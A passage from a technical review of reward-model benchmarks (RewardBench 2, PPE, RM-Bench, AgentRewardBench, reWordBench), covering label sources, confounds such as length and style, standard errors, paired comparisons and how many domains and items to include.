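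*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tests evaluators of web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. Experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories, the full records of an agent's observations and actions. They judged whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. Where two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

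Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main metric to fit the intended use. Precision is the share of trajectories marked successful that really were. Developers often fine-tune agents on trajectories that a judge has marked as successful, so every false success teaches the agent a mistake. No LLM judge reached 70% precision. The rules that come with the web benchmarks reached 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule, for instance, required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it.

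Precision also depends on the agent, which is one reason to name the agent in the claim. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful trajectories and 15% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the judge accepts 24 successes and 10.5 failures per 100 trajectories, for a precision of 70%. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the judge accepts 8 successes and 13.5 failures, and precision falls to 37%. AgentRewardBench uses four agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025, so its precision figures may not hold for newer agents. It also covers only web tasks, and Im points out that none of them comes with a policy document.

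Paul and Gurevych (2026) introduced Themis-CodeRewardBench in *Themis*. It covers five criteria for judging code and eight programming languages. They tested more than 50 reward models and found them weak on criteria other than functional correctness, meaning whether the code does its job. A benchmark that only ran the code would have missed this weakness. Because Themis-CodeRewardBench covers only code, it can't show how well a reward model would judge an assistant's emails. *BigCodeArena* (2025) uses about 4,700 human votes on practical coding tasks, and tests reward models with and without showing them the code's output.

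A benchmark can match the topic of the intended use and still miss important errors. *ToolRM* (2025) introduced FC-RewardBench, which has 1,500 items, each with a correct and an incorrect call to a software tool. Another paper with the same short title, *ToolRM* (2025), objected that the items cover only single-turn tasks and that strong reward models can spot the incorrect calls too easily. The second paper replaced these items with multi-turn tasks and mistakes made by seven stronger models.

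A reward model that judges tool calls perfectly may still miss that a fluent final answer contradicts what the tool returned. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) gives this example to explain why its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has the reward model compare whole trajectories.

### Is a public general benchmark still useful?

Gehrmann doubts general benchmarks because reward models follow the policies of particular organisations. Doubts about such benchmarks have a longer history. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticism of benchmarks, cites an argument that presenting a benchmark as general-purpose is "ultimately dangerous and deceptive", partly because it leads people to underreport the subjective judgments in the data. Gehrmann adds that a reward model may do badly on a public benchmark because it fits its own organisation well. He also worries that companies will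 keep their best methods private if those methods are too closely tied to internal policies.

Malik and colleagues have a reasonable answer for much of their benchmark. Its items on facts, exact instructions and mathematics have the same right answers for every organisation. They tried to keep the safety items conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, and they checked every item by hand. They recommend the scores only as a guide to choosing a reward model for uses such as best-of-N, and warn PPO users to consider their own training set-up.

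RewardBench 2 reports a strong correlation between its scores and best-of-N results, which supports using the benchmark to predict downstream performance. But the seven downstream tasks cover mathematics, code, factual questions, instruction following, general reasoning and chat. None of them tests refusals, so the correlation provides little evidence about the domain where organisations disagree most.

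An organisation that rejects the safety labels can leave them out and average the other five domains. Among the top seven models in the published ranking, this swaps only one pair, with Gemini 2.5 Pro going from 0.5 points behind Databricks' PGRM to 0.3 points ahead. The dispute therefore matters little for drawing up a shortlist, but much more for the final choice. The organisation can't tell from the remaining items which reward model follows its own rules, so it needs its own items to test this.

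Gehrmann still considers public standards critical for offensive and undesirable content, provided that developers are open about the policies behind them. An organisation could then look for a benchmark whose policy resembles its own. Preferences can also differ among an organisation's users, which is the subject of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026).

### A claim for an invented team

Suppose a company sells accounting software and runs an assistant that writes scripts for customers and answers billing questions. The assistant can also propose refunds, which the software carries out. The company plans to sample eight responses to each request and send the one a reward model scores highest.

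The team can use RewardBench 2 without its safety domain to draw up a shortlist, and Themis-CodeRewardBench to look for weaknesses in judging code. Neither contains the company's refund rules, so the team also builds a benchmark from its own requests, with eight responses from its own assistant per item. A polite answer that proposes a forbidden refund has to count as a failure. The team writes down this claim before collecting any items:

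> If one of the five reward models on our shortlist scores at least five points higher than another on our benchmark, it will select more acceptable answers when we use best-of-8 sampling with the current release of our assistant on a random sample of last quarter's requests. A coding answer is acceptable if it passes our hidden tests. A support answer is acceptable if it resolves the request, complies with our refund policy, and proposes an account change only when one is due. We make this claim separately for coding and for support. We do not make it for PPO training, later releases of the assistant, or programming languages other than Python and JavaScript.

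## Choosing how many tasks, prompts and responses to include

On a fixed budget, adding domains to a benchmark means including fewer prompts in each domain or fewer responses to each prompt. Extra domains reduce the precision of the overall average only slightly, but they make each domain's score much less precise. The right number of domains therefore depends on whether anyone will use the domain scores separately.

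### What the item counts in RewardBench 2 allow

A different set of items of the same kind would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error (SE) measures how large such chance differences typically are. For a reward model that passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

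RewardBench 2 divides its 1,865 items unevenly among six domains. The table shows the scores, with standard errors from the formula, of a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The standard error for Ties is approximate because that score isn't plain accuracy.

| Domain | Items | Score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 |
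| Precise instruction following | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 |
| Focus (keeping to the topic) | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 76.4 | 4.2 |
| Average of the six | 1,865 | 72.8 | 1.2 |

The model's true accuracy on precise instruction following could be anywhere from about 37% to 52%. The average is much more precise because chance errors in different domains partly cancel:

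$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_6^2} \approx 1.2$$

If the same 1,865 items covered twenty domains, each domain would have about 93 items and its score would have a standard error of about 5 points (4.6 at 73% accuracy, 5.2 at 50%). Two reward models could then differ by 10 points in a domain by chance. But the standard error of the twenty-domain average would be only about 1.0 point, slightly lower than with six domains.

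RewardBench 2 gives each domain the same weight, so one Ties item affects the average as much as almost five Focus items. Spreading the items evenly, with 311 in each of the six domains, would make the average more precise, reducing its standard error to about 1.0. To get the same improvement without changing the proportions, Malik and colleagues would need about 60% more items.

They may still have had good reason to split the items unevenly, because some cost more than others. They checked every mathematics item by hand, since even strong language models grade mathematics unreliably. For Focus, they checked only the method that produced the wrong responses. For a given budget, the average is most precise when the number of items in each domain is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/c}$, where $c$ is the cost of an item. If mathematics items cost four times as much as others, the best number of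 them, relative to the other domains, is half what it would be if all items cost the same.

### Comparing reward models on the same items

A tester usually wants to know which of two reward models is better. Since both models take the same items, the tester can compare them item by item, and only the items on which exactly one of them passes affect the difference. If model A alone passes a share $a$ of the items and model B alone passes a share $b$, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

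$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose reward model A passes 80 of the 160 precise instruction following items and reward model B passes 71, a lead of 5.6 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be 5.6 points. But if both models are scored on the same items, and A alone passes 21 while B alone passes 12, the paired standard error is 3.6 points. Without pairing, the tester would need about 2.4 times as many items to get this precision. Even with pairing, the lead is only 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

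*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this and related cases, and recommends reporting paired differences when comparing models on the same test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

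Testers can also overstate precision by counting related items as independent. If an author writes five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, a reward model that fails one version will probably fail the others. With $m$ versions per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, $n$ items carry as much information as $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If the correlation is 0.6, the 500 paraphrases are equivalent to about 147 independent items. The same applies to M-RewardBench, whose 23 languages share the same underlying prompts. The translations allow comparisons between languages, but they add much less precision to the overall average than new prompts would.

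Testing more domains also makes it more likely that one model will seem better than another by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing $K$ models means testing $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 10 pairs for five models. Twenty domains bring the total to 200 comparisons. If all five models were equally good in every domain, a tester using the usual 5% threshold would still expect to find about ten "significant" differences, so someone who favours one model could probably find a domain in which it seems to win.

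### What Wen and colleagues found about prompts and responses

A precise score is useful only if it predicts results. In an early controlled experiment on this, Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) varied the prompts and responses to see which made accuracy more informative.

The researchers used reward models in place of true human preferences. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the truth, while the other nine were tested as imperfect reward models, giving 90 pairings.

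For each pairing, Wen and colleagues measured the imperfect model's accuracy on RewardBench, using the true model to determine which responses were better. They then used the imperfect model to improve a policy, also Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the 2,733 distinct RewardBench prompts. They did this with both best-of-N sampling, at 1,280 responses per prompt, and PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

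To measure the result, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{imperfect}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average score from the true model. The three policies are the starting policy, the one optimised for the imperfect model and the one optimised for the true model. If they score 2, 5 and 6 respectively, the ratio is 0.75. Wen and colleagues use this ratio to measure policy regret, the loss from optimising for the wrong reward, although a higher ratio means less regret.

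Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

Wen and colleagues also looked at where the most accurate reward model's policy ranked among the nine. They averaged 1 divided by its rank, so a policy that always came first would score 1. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, while choosing at random would give about 0.31. Choosing a reward model by accuracy is therefore better than choosing at random, but the most accurate model is often not the best one.

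#### Which responses to include

A test set whose responses all came from the policy didn't clearly predict results better than RewardBench's original mixture of responses from many models, though it might seem the most relevant. For best-of-N, its correlation with results was 0.64, against 0.75 for the mixture. For PPO, it did slightly better than the mixture (0.65 against 0.61), but the gap is smaller than the typical variation between resampled test sets.

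The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards responses with high true scores, so the reward model's judgments of good responses matter more. A benchmark that tests reward models for PPO should therefore include a larger share of strong responses.

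#### Which categories predict which results

Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy and results separately for five categories of prompt. The table shows how well accuracy in the same category predicted the results, compared with accuracy in the best of the other four categories.

| Results in | Best-of-N: same category | Best-of-N: best other category | PPO: same category | PPO: best other category |
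|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (hard chat) | 0.35 | 0.61 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.66 (safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (safety) |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.34 (hard chat) | 0.15 | 0.31 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (hard chat) | 0.53 | 0.52 (hard chat) |

Accuracy in a category was the best predictor of best-of-N results in that category for hard chat, code and mathematics, and a close second for safety. The case for a separate domain is strongest for mathematics, because accuracy in the other categories was a poor predictor of mathematics results. It is weakest for easy chat, because accuracy on hard chat items predicted easy chat results better than accuracy on easy chat items did.

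For PPO, accuracy in a category was the best predictor of results in that category only for code and, by a negligible margin, safety. Mathematics accuracy was the worst of the five predictors of mathematics results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. This makes sense because PPO updates one set of weights using all the prompts, whereas in best-of-N the response chosen for one prompt doesn't affect the others. A developer who uses PPO therefore can't assume that a reward model that scores well on mathematics will make the policy better at it.

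When GPT-4o reworded some of the test prompts without changing their meaning, the correlation stayed fairly stable for best-of-N but fell steadily for PPO as the share of reworded prompts rose.

#### More responses or more prompts

Five responses per prompt give ten pairs for testing the reward model instead of one. In the experiment, this raised the correlation between accuracy and best-of-N results from 0.635 to 0.656, and the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.642 to 0.671. Both gains are smaller than the typical variation between resampled test sets.

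Wen and colleagues then held the total number of responses constant. More responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Beyond about 5,500 total responses, the correlation barely improved however they divided the responses among prompts.

This comparison doesn't account for the amount of labelling required. Ranking five responses can take seven comparisons, so 700 comparisons can cover either 100 prompts with five ranked responses each or 700 prompts with one labelled pair each. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, but the benefit faded quickly when there were few comparisons. For PPO, extra responses gave no significant advantage.

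RewardBench 2 avoids having to rank responses because each item outside Ties needs only one right and three wrong responses. Using four responses per item also reduces the number of prompts needed for a given precision, which helps when prompts are scarce. For a reward model halfway between chance and a perfect score, 100 items with four responses measure its position on that scale as precisely as 180 items with two, although they require 400 responses rather than 360.

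Benchmark designers should include more responses per prompt when a program can check them, as with final answers in mathematics or code with tests. When people have to rank the responses, adding more prompts will often be more useful. Tests for best-of-N with a large N are an exception and need many responses per prompt, because they have to catch rare bad responses that the reward model scores too highly.

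#### How far the results carry over

The main weakness of the experiment is that the reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong. Real reward models also differ in their biases, such as a preference for long answers. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well. They suggest these reward models may have been too similar to tell apart.

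The PPO results also depend on the training settings. In a further experiment with the same reward models, the correlation was 0.48 with no penalty for moving away from the starting model and 0.67 with a moderate penalty. The main results also used no penalty, but the correlation there was 0.61, so differences of 0.1 deserve little weight.

### How much breadth improves a ranking

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates how much a wider range of tasks improves a ranking of AI agents. It analyses 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, covering web browsing, programming, science and customer service. The attempts came from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions.

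The researchers estimated how much of the variation in results came from lasting differences between models and how much from other sources. They define reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects the lasting differences, counting only variation that can change the ranking. It is 1 if a new set of tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds would give the same ranking, and 0 if the ranking is pure chance. For $B$ benchmarks, $N$ tasks in total and one scaffold, their estimates give roughly

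$$\text{reliability} \approx \frac{0.61}{0.61 + 0.13 + 0.57/B + 4.06/N}$$

The 0.61 represents lasting differences between models, and the 0.13 represents how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. The 0.57 represents models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and the 4.06 represents luck with individual tasks.

With 450 tasks from one benchmark, the formula gives a reliability of 0.46. Unlimited tasks from that benchmark would raise it only to 0.47, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the 0.57. Spreading the 450 tasks over nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75. The researchers project a similar rise, from about 0.44 to 0.75, with the same number of tasks.

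Using a few tasks from each of many benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. According to Hardy and colleagues, about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

These numbers don't transfer directly to reward models. The formula treats a model's special strength on one benchmark as noise, which suits a general ranking but not a developer who needs a reward model for mathematics. The 0.57 comes from agents, and if reward models' strengths vary less across domains than agents' do, breadth will improve reward model rankings less. The 0.13 has no counterpart for scalar reward models, which need no scaffold, though the prompt given to an LLM judge may have a similar effect.

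Hardy and colleagues also warn that a reliable benchmark can still be invalid. For instance, it could reliably rank reward models by how much they favour longer responses.

### Finding out whether domains are redundant

An extra domain adds little to a ranking if it puts the reward models in the same order as the existing ones. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a measure of how many independent signals a set of tests contains. They take a table of models' results, subtract each test's average, and use a standard statistical method to split the remaining variation into independent components. If component $i$ accounts for a share $\lambda_i$ of the variation, the effective dimensionality is

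$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Two components that each account for half of the variation give an ED of 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, the ED is 1.2.

The Open LLM Leaderboard reports six benchmark scores for each language model, but its ED across 4,576 models is 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of instruction following, changes it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark. Averaging redundant benchmarks also gives extra weight to the ability they both measure.

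Category names are a poor guide to breadth. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that these form only seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript measured nearly the same thing. In the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, 100 tasks that used a single programming library had an ED of about 18, compared with about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries.

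ED overstates the number of independent abilities, especially when results are only pass or fail. BigCodeBench as a whole has an ED of 29, but only about eight of its components are stronger than chance would produce. ED also depends on the models tested. With 10 models instead of 153, BigCodeBench's ED falls from 29 to 7.

Sha and Zhao studied models that solve tasks rather than judge answers, so their figures don't show which reward model domains are redundant. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. The correlations between these five sets of scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, so most of these benchmarks look redundant.

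However, three of the 17 were deliberately weak models trained on flipped labels, and one of these scored only 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Almost any benchmark would put them last, which pushes all the correlations up. Without these three, the published scores give much lower correlations with RewardBench 2:

| Correlation with RewardBench 2 | All 17 reward models | Without the three weak models |
|---|---|---|
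| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| PPE, automatically checked answers | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Part of the drop is expected, because noise matters more when the models are closer together. But a developer choosing among good candidates has to compare models that are close together, so human votes may add a lot of information that RewardBench 2 lacks.

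Reward models that score higher on one domain of a benchmark can score lower on another. Malik and colleagues list their best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data. Across these 18 models, scores on factuality and Focus have a correlation of −0.46, largely because of the training data. For one base model, switching from the Tulu data to the Skywork data lowered factuality by 11 points and raised Focus by 22. An average hides most of this trade-off, so the two domains are worth reporting separately.

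### When to add a domain

The evidence supports a simple rule:

A domain is worth adding if the reward model will have to judge it in use, scores on the existing domains don't predict scores on it, and the budget covers enough well-labelled items to support the intended claim.

For the second condition, Sha and Zhao suggest that a new benchmark should correlate below 0.7 with every existing one, and they call anything above 0.9 redundant. These thresholds come from tests of language models, so they are only a starting point for reward models. An author can apply them by running a small pilot of the new domain on the reward models under consideration, leaving out obviously weak ones. The pilot can't be too small, because noise lowers correlations and can make a redundant domain look new.

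A domain can be worth keeping even when its scores correlate highly with those of other domains. Sha and Zhao note that two sets of items can test different abilities that happen to correlate in current models. A new training method could break that correlation. It therefore makes sense to keep a small domain for any failure that would do serious harm, however well other domains predict it. If a reward model makes no such error on 300 independent items, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on items of that kind is below about 1%.

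The number of items depends on what the domain is for. If it only has to contribute to an overall average, a few dozen may be enough, but the author shouldn't then use its score to compare reward models in that domain. To compare two models within a domain, the author needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(d - g^2)}{g^2}$$

items, where $g$ is the smallest gap in accuracy that matters and $d$ is the share of items on which exactly one model passes. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% threshold. If exactly one model passes 20% of the items, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 150 items and a 5-point gap about 620. The 160 items for precise instruction following in RewardBench 2 would therefore be about enough for a 10-point gap.

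The accounting software company wants to detect a 5-point lead in coding and in support separately. If one model passes and the other fails on 20% of the items, it needs about 1,240 items in total. If it can't afford more but adds spreadsheet formulas as a third domain, each domain would have about 413 items, and the smallest gap it could reliably detect would rise from 5 points to about 6. That loss of precision is worth accepting if many customers ask for formulas and the coding items turn out to be a poor guide to how well reward models judge formulas. If only a few customers ask, the company should include formulas among the coding items in proportion to how often they come up, without reporting a separate score.

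## Building test items that measure the intended quality

A test item is valid only if a reward model has to judge the intended quality to pass it. If right responses tend to be longer than wrong ones, for example, length is a confound, and a reward model that prefers long responses will score well. Benchmark designers usually remove confounds by discarding items or restricting which responses they use, so improving validity often reduces breadth or relevance somewhat.

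### Where labels come from

| Source of labels | What it measures | Where it fails | Domains it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd preference | Which response the voters liked | Voters miss factual errors and reward style | Almost any that voters can judge |
| Checkable correctness | Whether the answer, code or format passes an automatic check | It ignores everything outside the check | Mathematics, code, multiple choice, exact instructions |
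| Language model judge | Which response the judge would choose | The judge's errors and tastes become the standard | Almost any |
| Rubric with human review | Whether a response meets a written standard | The standard may be incomplete or disputed | Safety, medicine and other fields with experts |

Human preference labels can contain many errors, but it is hard to tell which ones are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test split of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same pairs, all three models agreed on only 38 errors and gave the same verdict on 48% of the pairs. They differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. A benchmark author who replaces human labels with one model's verdicts may therefore still end up with debatable labels.

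PPE and RewardBench 2 address such problems in opposite ways. Frick and colleagues built PPE from crowd votes and automatic checks, avoiding language model judges and expert annotators because either could introduce a bias. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues avoided crowd votes as too subjective and looked for items with a defensible right answer. Which choice is more valid depends on the claim being tested, since votes are good evidence of whether people will like a chat assistant but not of whether its medical facts are right.

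Limiting test items to questions with right answers leaves out personal taste. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B tops the published RewardBench 2 ranking, but it scores only 67% to 72% on the three domains of *Personalized RewardBench*, where no model exceeds 76%. The older internlm2-7b-reward beats it in two of the three domains.

Rubrics can make a subjective judgment more explicit. The annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) wrote their criteria from the instruction alone, which should stop them from fitting the criteria to a response they already liked. Earlier benchmarks with rubrics, such as HealthBench, each covered only one field, partly because expert criteria for one field are little use in another.

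### PPE and the case for natural mistakes

PPE's first dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 strong models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, then drew 16,038 pairs from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, so no single person's taste dominates. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, although 55% are in English. If the pairs leak into training data, the developers can collect new ones from the same website. Because of the moderation filter, the votes contain little evidence about safety.

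The second dataset uses five benchmarks with automatic checks:

- MMLU Pro for general knowledge
- MATH for mathematics
- GPQA for science
- MBPP Plus for short programs
- IFEval for exact instructions

The final set has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from one of four language models, for a total of 81,760 responses. Because all the responses to a prompt come from the same model, a reward model can't pass by recognising which ones came from a stronger model.

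Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This removes many lucky guesses, such as the right multiple-choice letter after nonsensical reasoning. It also removes prompts on which mistakes are rare, although tests for best-of-N sampling need such prompts.

Many other benchmarks create wrong responses by asking a language model to insert an error or by changing the prompt. Frick and colleagues reject this approach because such errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. A reward model could learn to spot the signs of a deliberately induced error and still miss ordinary mistakes. In PPE's second dataset, every wrong response comes from a model's attempt at a correct answer.

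Malik and colleagues tested part of this objection when they built their factuality items. They tried wrong responses that models had written naturally, ones from models instructed to make subtle errors, and a mixture. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models to detect, which is consistent with the objection. A factuality benchmark with only artificial errors would therefore tend to overstate how many natural errors a reward model catches. But using only natural errors would have left fewer items, so they chose the mixture.

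Natural responses have confounds too. Frick and colleagues' NaiveVerbosityModel baseline always prefers the longer response. Its accuracy averages 46% on pairs from the five benchmarks, close to chance, but only 31% on the programming pairs. Always choosing the shorter program would therefore be correct about 69% of the time, which beats 14 of the 15 reward models and judges in the published table. A high score on those pairs is weak evidence that a reward model can evaluate code.

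### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions from real users, collected with their consent through the WildChat project. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations and cut them from about 3,000 to 1,865. They then built each domain differently.

For factuality, GPT-4o labeled responses as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded items where its choice differed from GPT-4o's label, which removed around 30%. This filters out errors that only one judge makes, but it probably also removes many of the subtlest items, since good judges disagree on those.

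The discard rate doesn't show how accurate the remaining labels are. If each judge is right 83% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on about 70% of items, and only 1.4% of the surviving labels are wrong. But they would also agree on 70% of items if both were right on 60% and made the same mistake on 10%, and then one surviving label in seven would be wrong. Only a human check of the surviving items can distinguish these cases. Malik and colleagues did spot checks. The GPT-4o version that judged the responses also wrote some of them, which is another weakness.

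The instruction-following items add a constraint to a user's question, such as using an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a program checks whether each response complies. If the compliant response came from a better model than the others, a reward model could pass by choosing the best-written response and ignoring the constraint. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same model. They also dropped the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because complying made the answers much worse. These items therefore don't measure how a reward model weighs a broken instruction against a better answer, though users often face that trade-off.

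In mathematics, several models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the provisional answer key. A small language model then compared the other answers with this key. Both steps can go wrong, for instance when two correct answers use different units or rounding, so the researchers checked every item by hand, which removes these errors. The method still favours questions that models usually get right, because a correct answer that few models find won't be the most common one.

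The safety items use rubrics from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model shouldn't comply with a request. GPT-4o applied the rubrics, and the researchers verified every item. They left out four categories on which developers disagree or change their minds: subjective matters, requests the model's format can't handle, underspecified questions, and requests that treat the model as human. These exclusions make the labels easier to defend, but the benchmark can't help an organisation mainly concerned with one of those categories.

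The construction also leaves a confound in the safety items. The researchers describe each item as having one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always prefers refusals would get full marks. RM-Bench avoids this by including 157 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is to answer.

For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote the user's question, and the answer to the altered question served as a wrong response to the original. In one item, the user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes the bomb's long-term environmental effects. All the responses can be fluent and factually correct, so writing quality is less likely to skew the results. But the mistakes are artificial, and top reward models now find almost all of them.

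Malik and colleagues wrote the Ties items themselves with help from AI models. The accuracy part of the score requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. The other part requires the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "violet" 2.2 and "brown" 1.9 as colours of the rainbow. It passes the accuracy part but fails the comparison, because the gap between right and wrong (2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3) is smaller than the gap between the two right answers (0.8). The comparison penalises arbitrary preferences among equally good answers, which accuracy alone would miss. The method needs questions whose right answers are easy to list, which excludes most advice and creative writing. It also doesn't suit judges that only pick a winner, so *Beyond Rubrics* drops the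 Ties domain.

### Style and length

RM-Bench measures style bias by varying style separately from correctness. GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with Markdown formatting. Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting from each right and wrong response, then summarise the plain version. This gave three styles of each response, and pairing each right version with each wrong one gave nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, the same style in three "normal" ones, and the less elaborate style in three "hard" ones.

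The table combines results from Liu and colleagues with a recent score from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which is in the last row.

| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

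The first Skywork model had the best average when RM-Bench came out, yet its accuracy fell by 42 points when only the styles of the responses changed. On hard pairs, where the right response is the plainer one, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, far below chance. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better on these pairs. A benchmark that only included long wrong responses would make SOLAR look better than it is.

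The hard comparisons also have a validity problem. In the chat domain, the short correct responses average 40 tokens, while the long, formatted incorrect ones average 489. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, argue that forcing a response to be brief can harm it more than the inserted mistake does. A user might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one small error to a one-sentence summary without it. Normal accuracy is therefore the safer measure of whether a reward model recognises correct content, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy is useful as a separate measure of style bias.

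### Rewording

A reward model should rank a response the same way after a harmless change in wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models for this by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench items. Some transformations used templates, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others introduced typos, speech recognition errors or paraphrases, and a third group targeted code, mathematics or safety.

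The mathematics items had a confound that controlling for length would miss. Every correct solution put its answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The scalar reward model with the highest original accuracy also lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

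Some of the transformations are not fair tests of ordinary use. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. Few users would do this, though a policy might learn a similar trick during training. Ordinary paraphrasing reduced accuracy much less. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, it lowered chat accuracy by 5.0 points, while the other transformations lowered it by 15.9.

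They trained a second version of this reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The table shows accuracy on the original and transformed items.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard, original | Robust, original | Standard, transformed | Robust, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
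| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The standard version of the reward model scores higher than the robust version in every RewardBench category, but the robust version scores higher on the transformed items in three of the four. When Wu and colleagues used both versions to select or train on the best of 64 responses, a language model judge preferred the robust version's results more often, in up to 59% of comparisons. This is only one pair of reward models, but the transformed items predicted the judge's preference better than the original RewardBench items did.

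### Preference for the base model's own outputs

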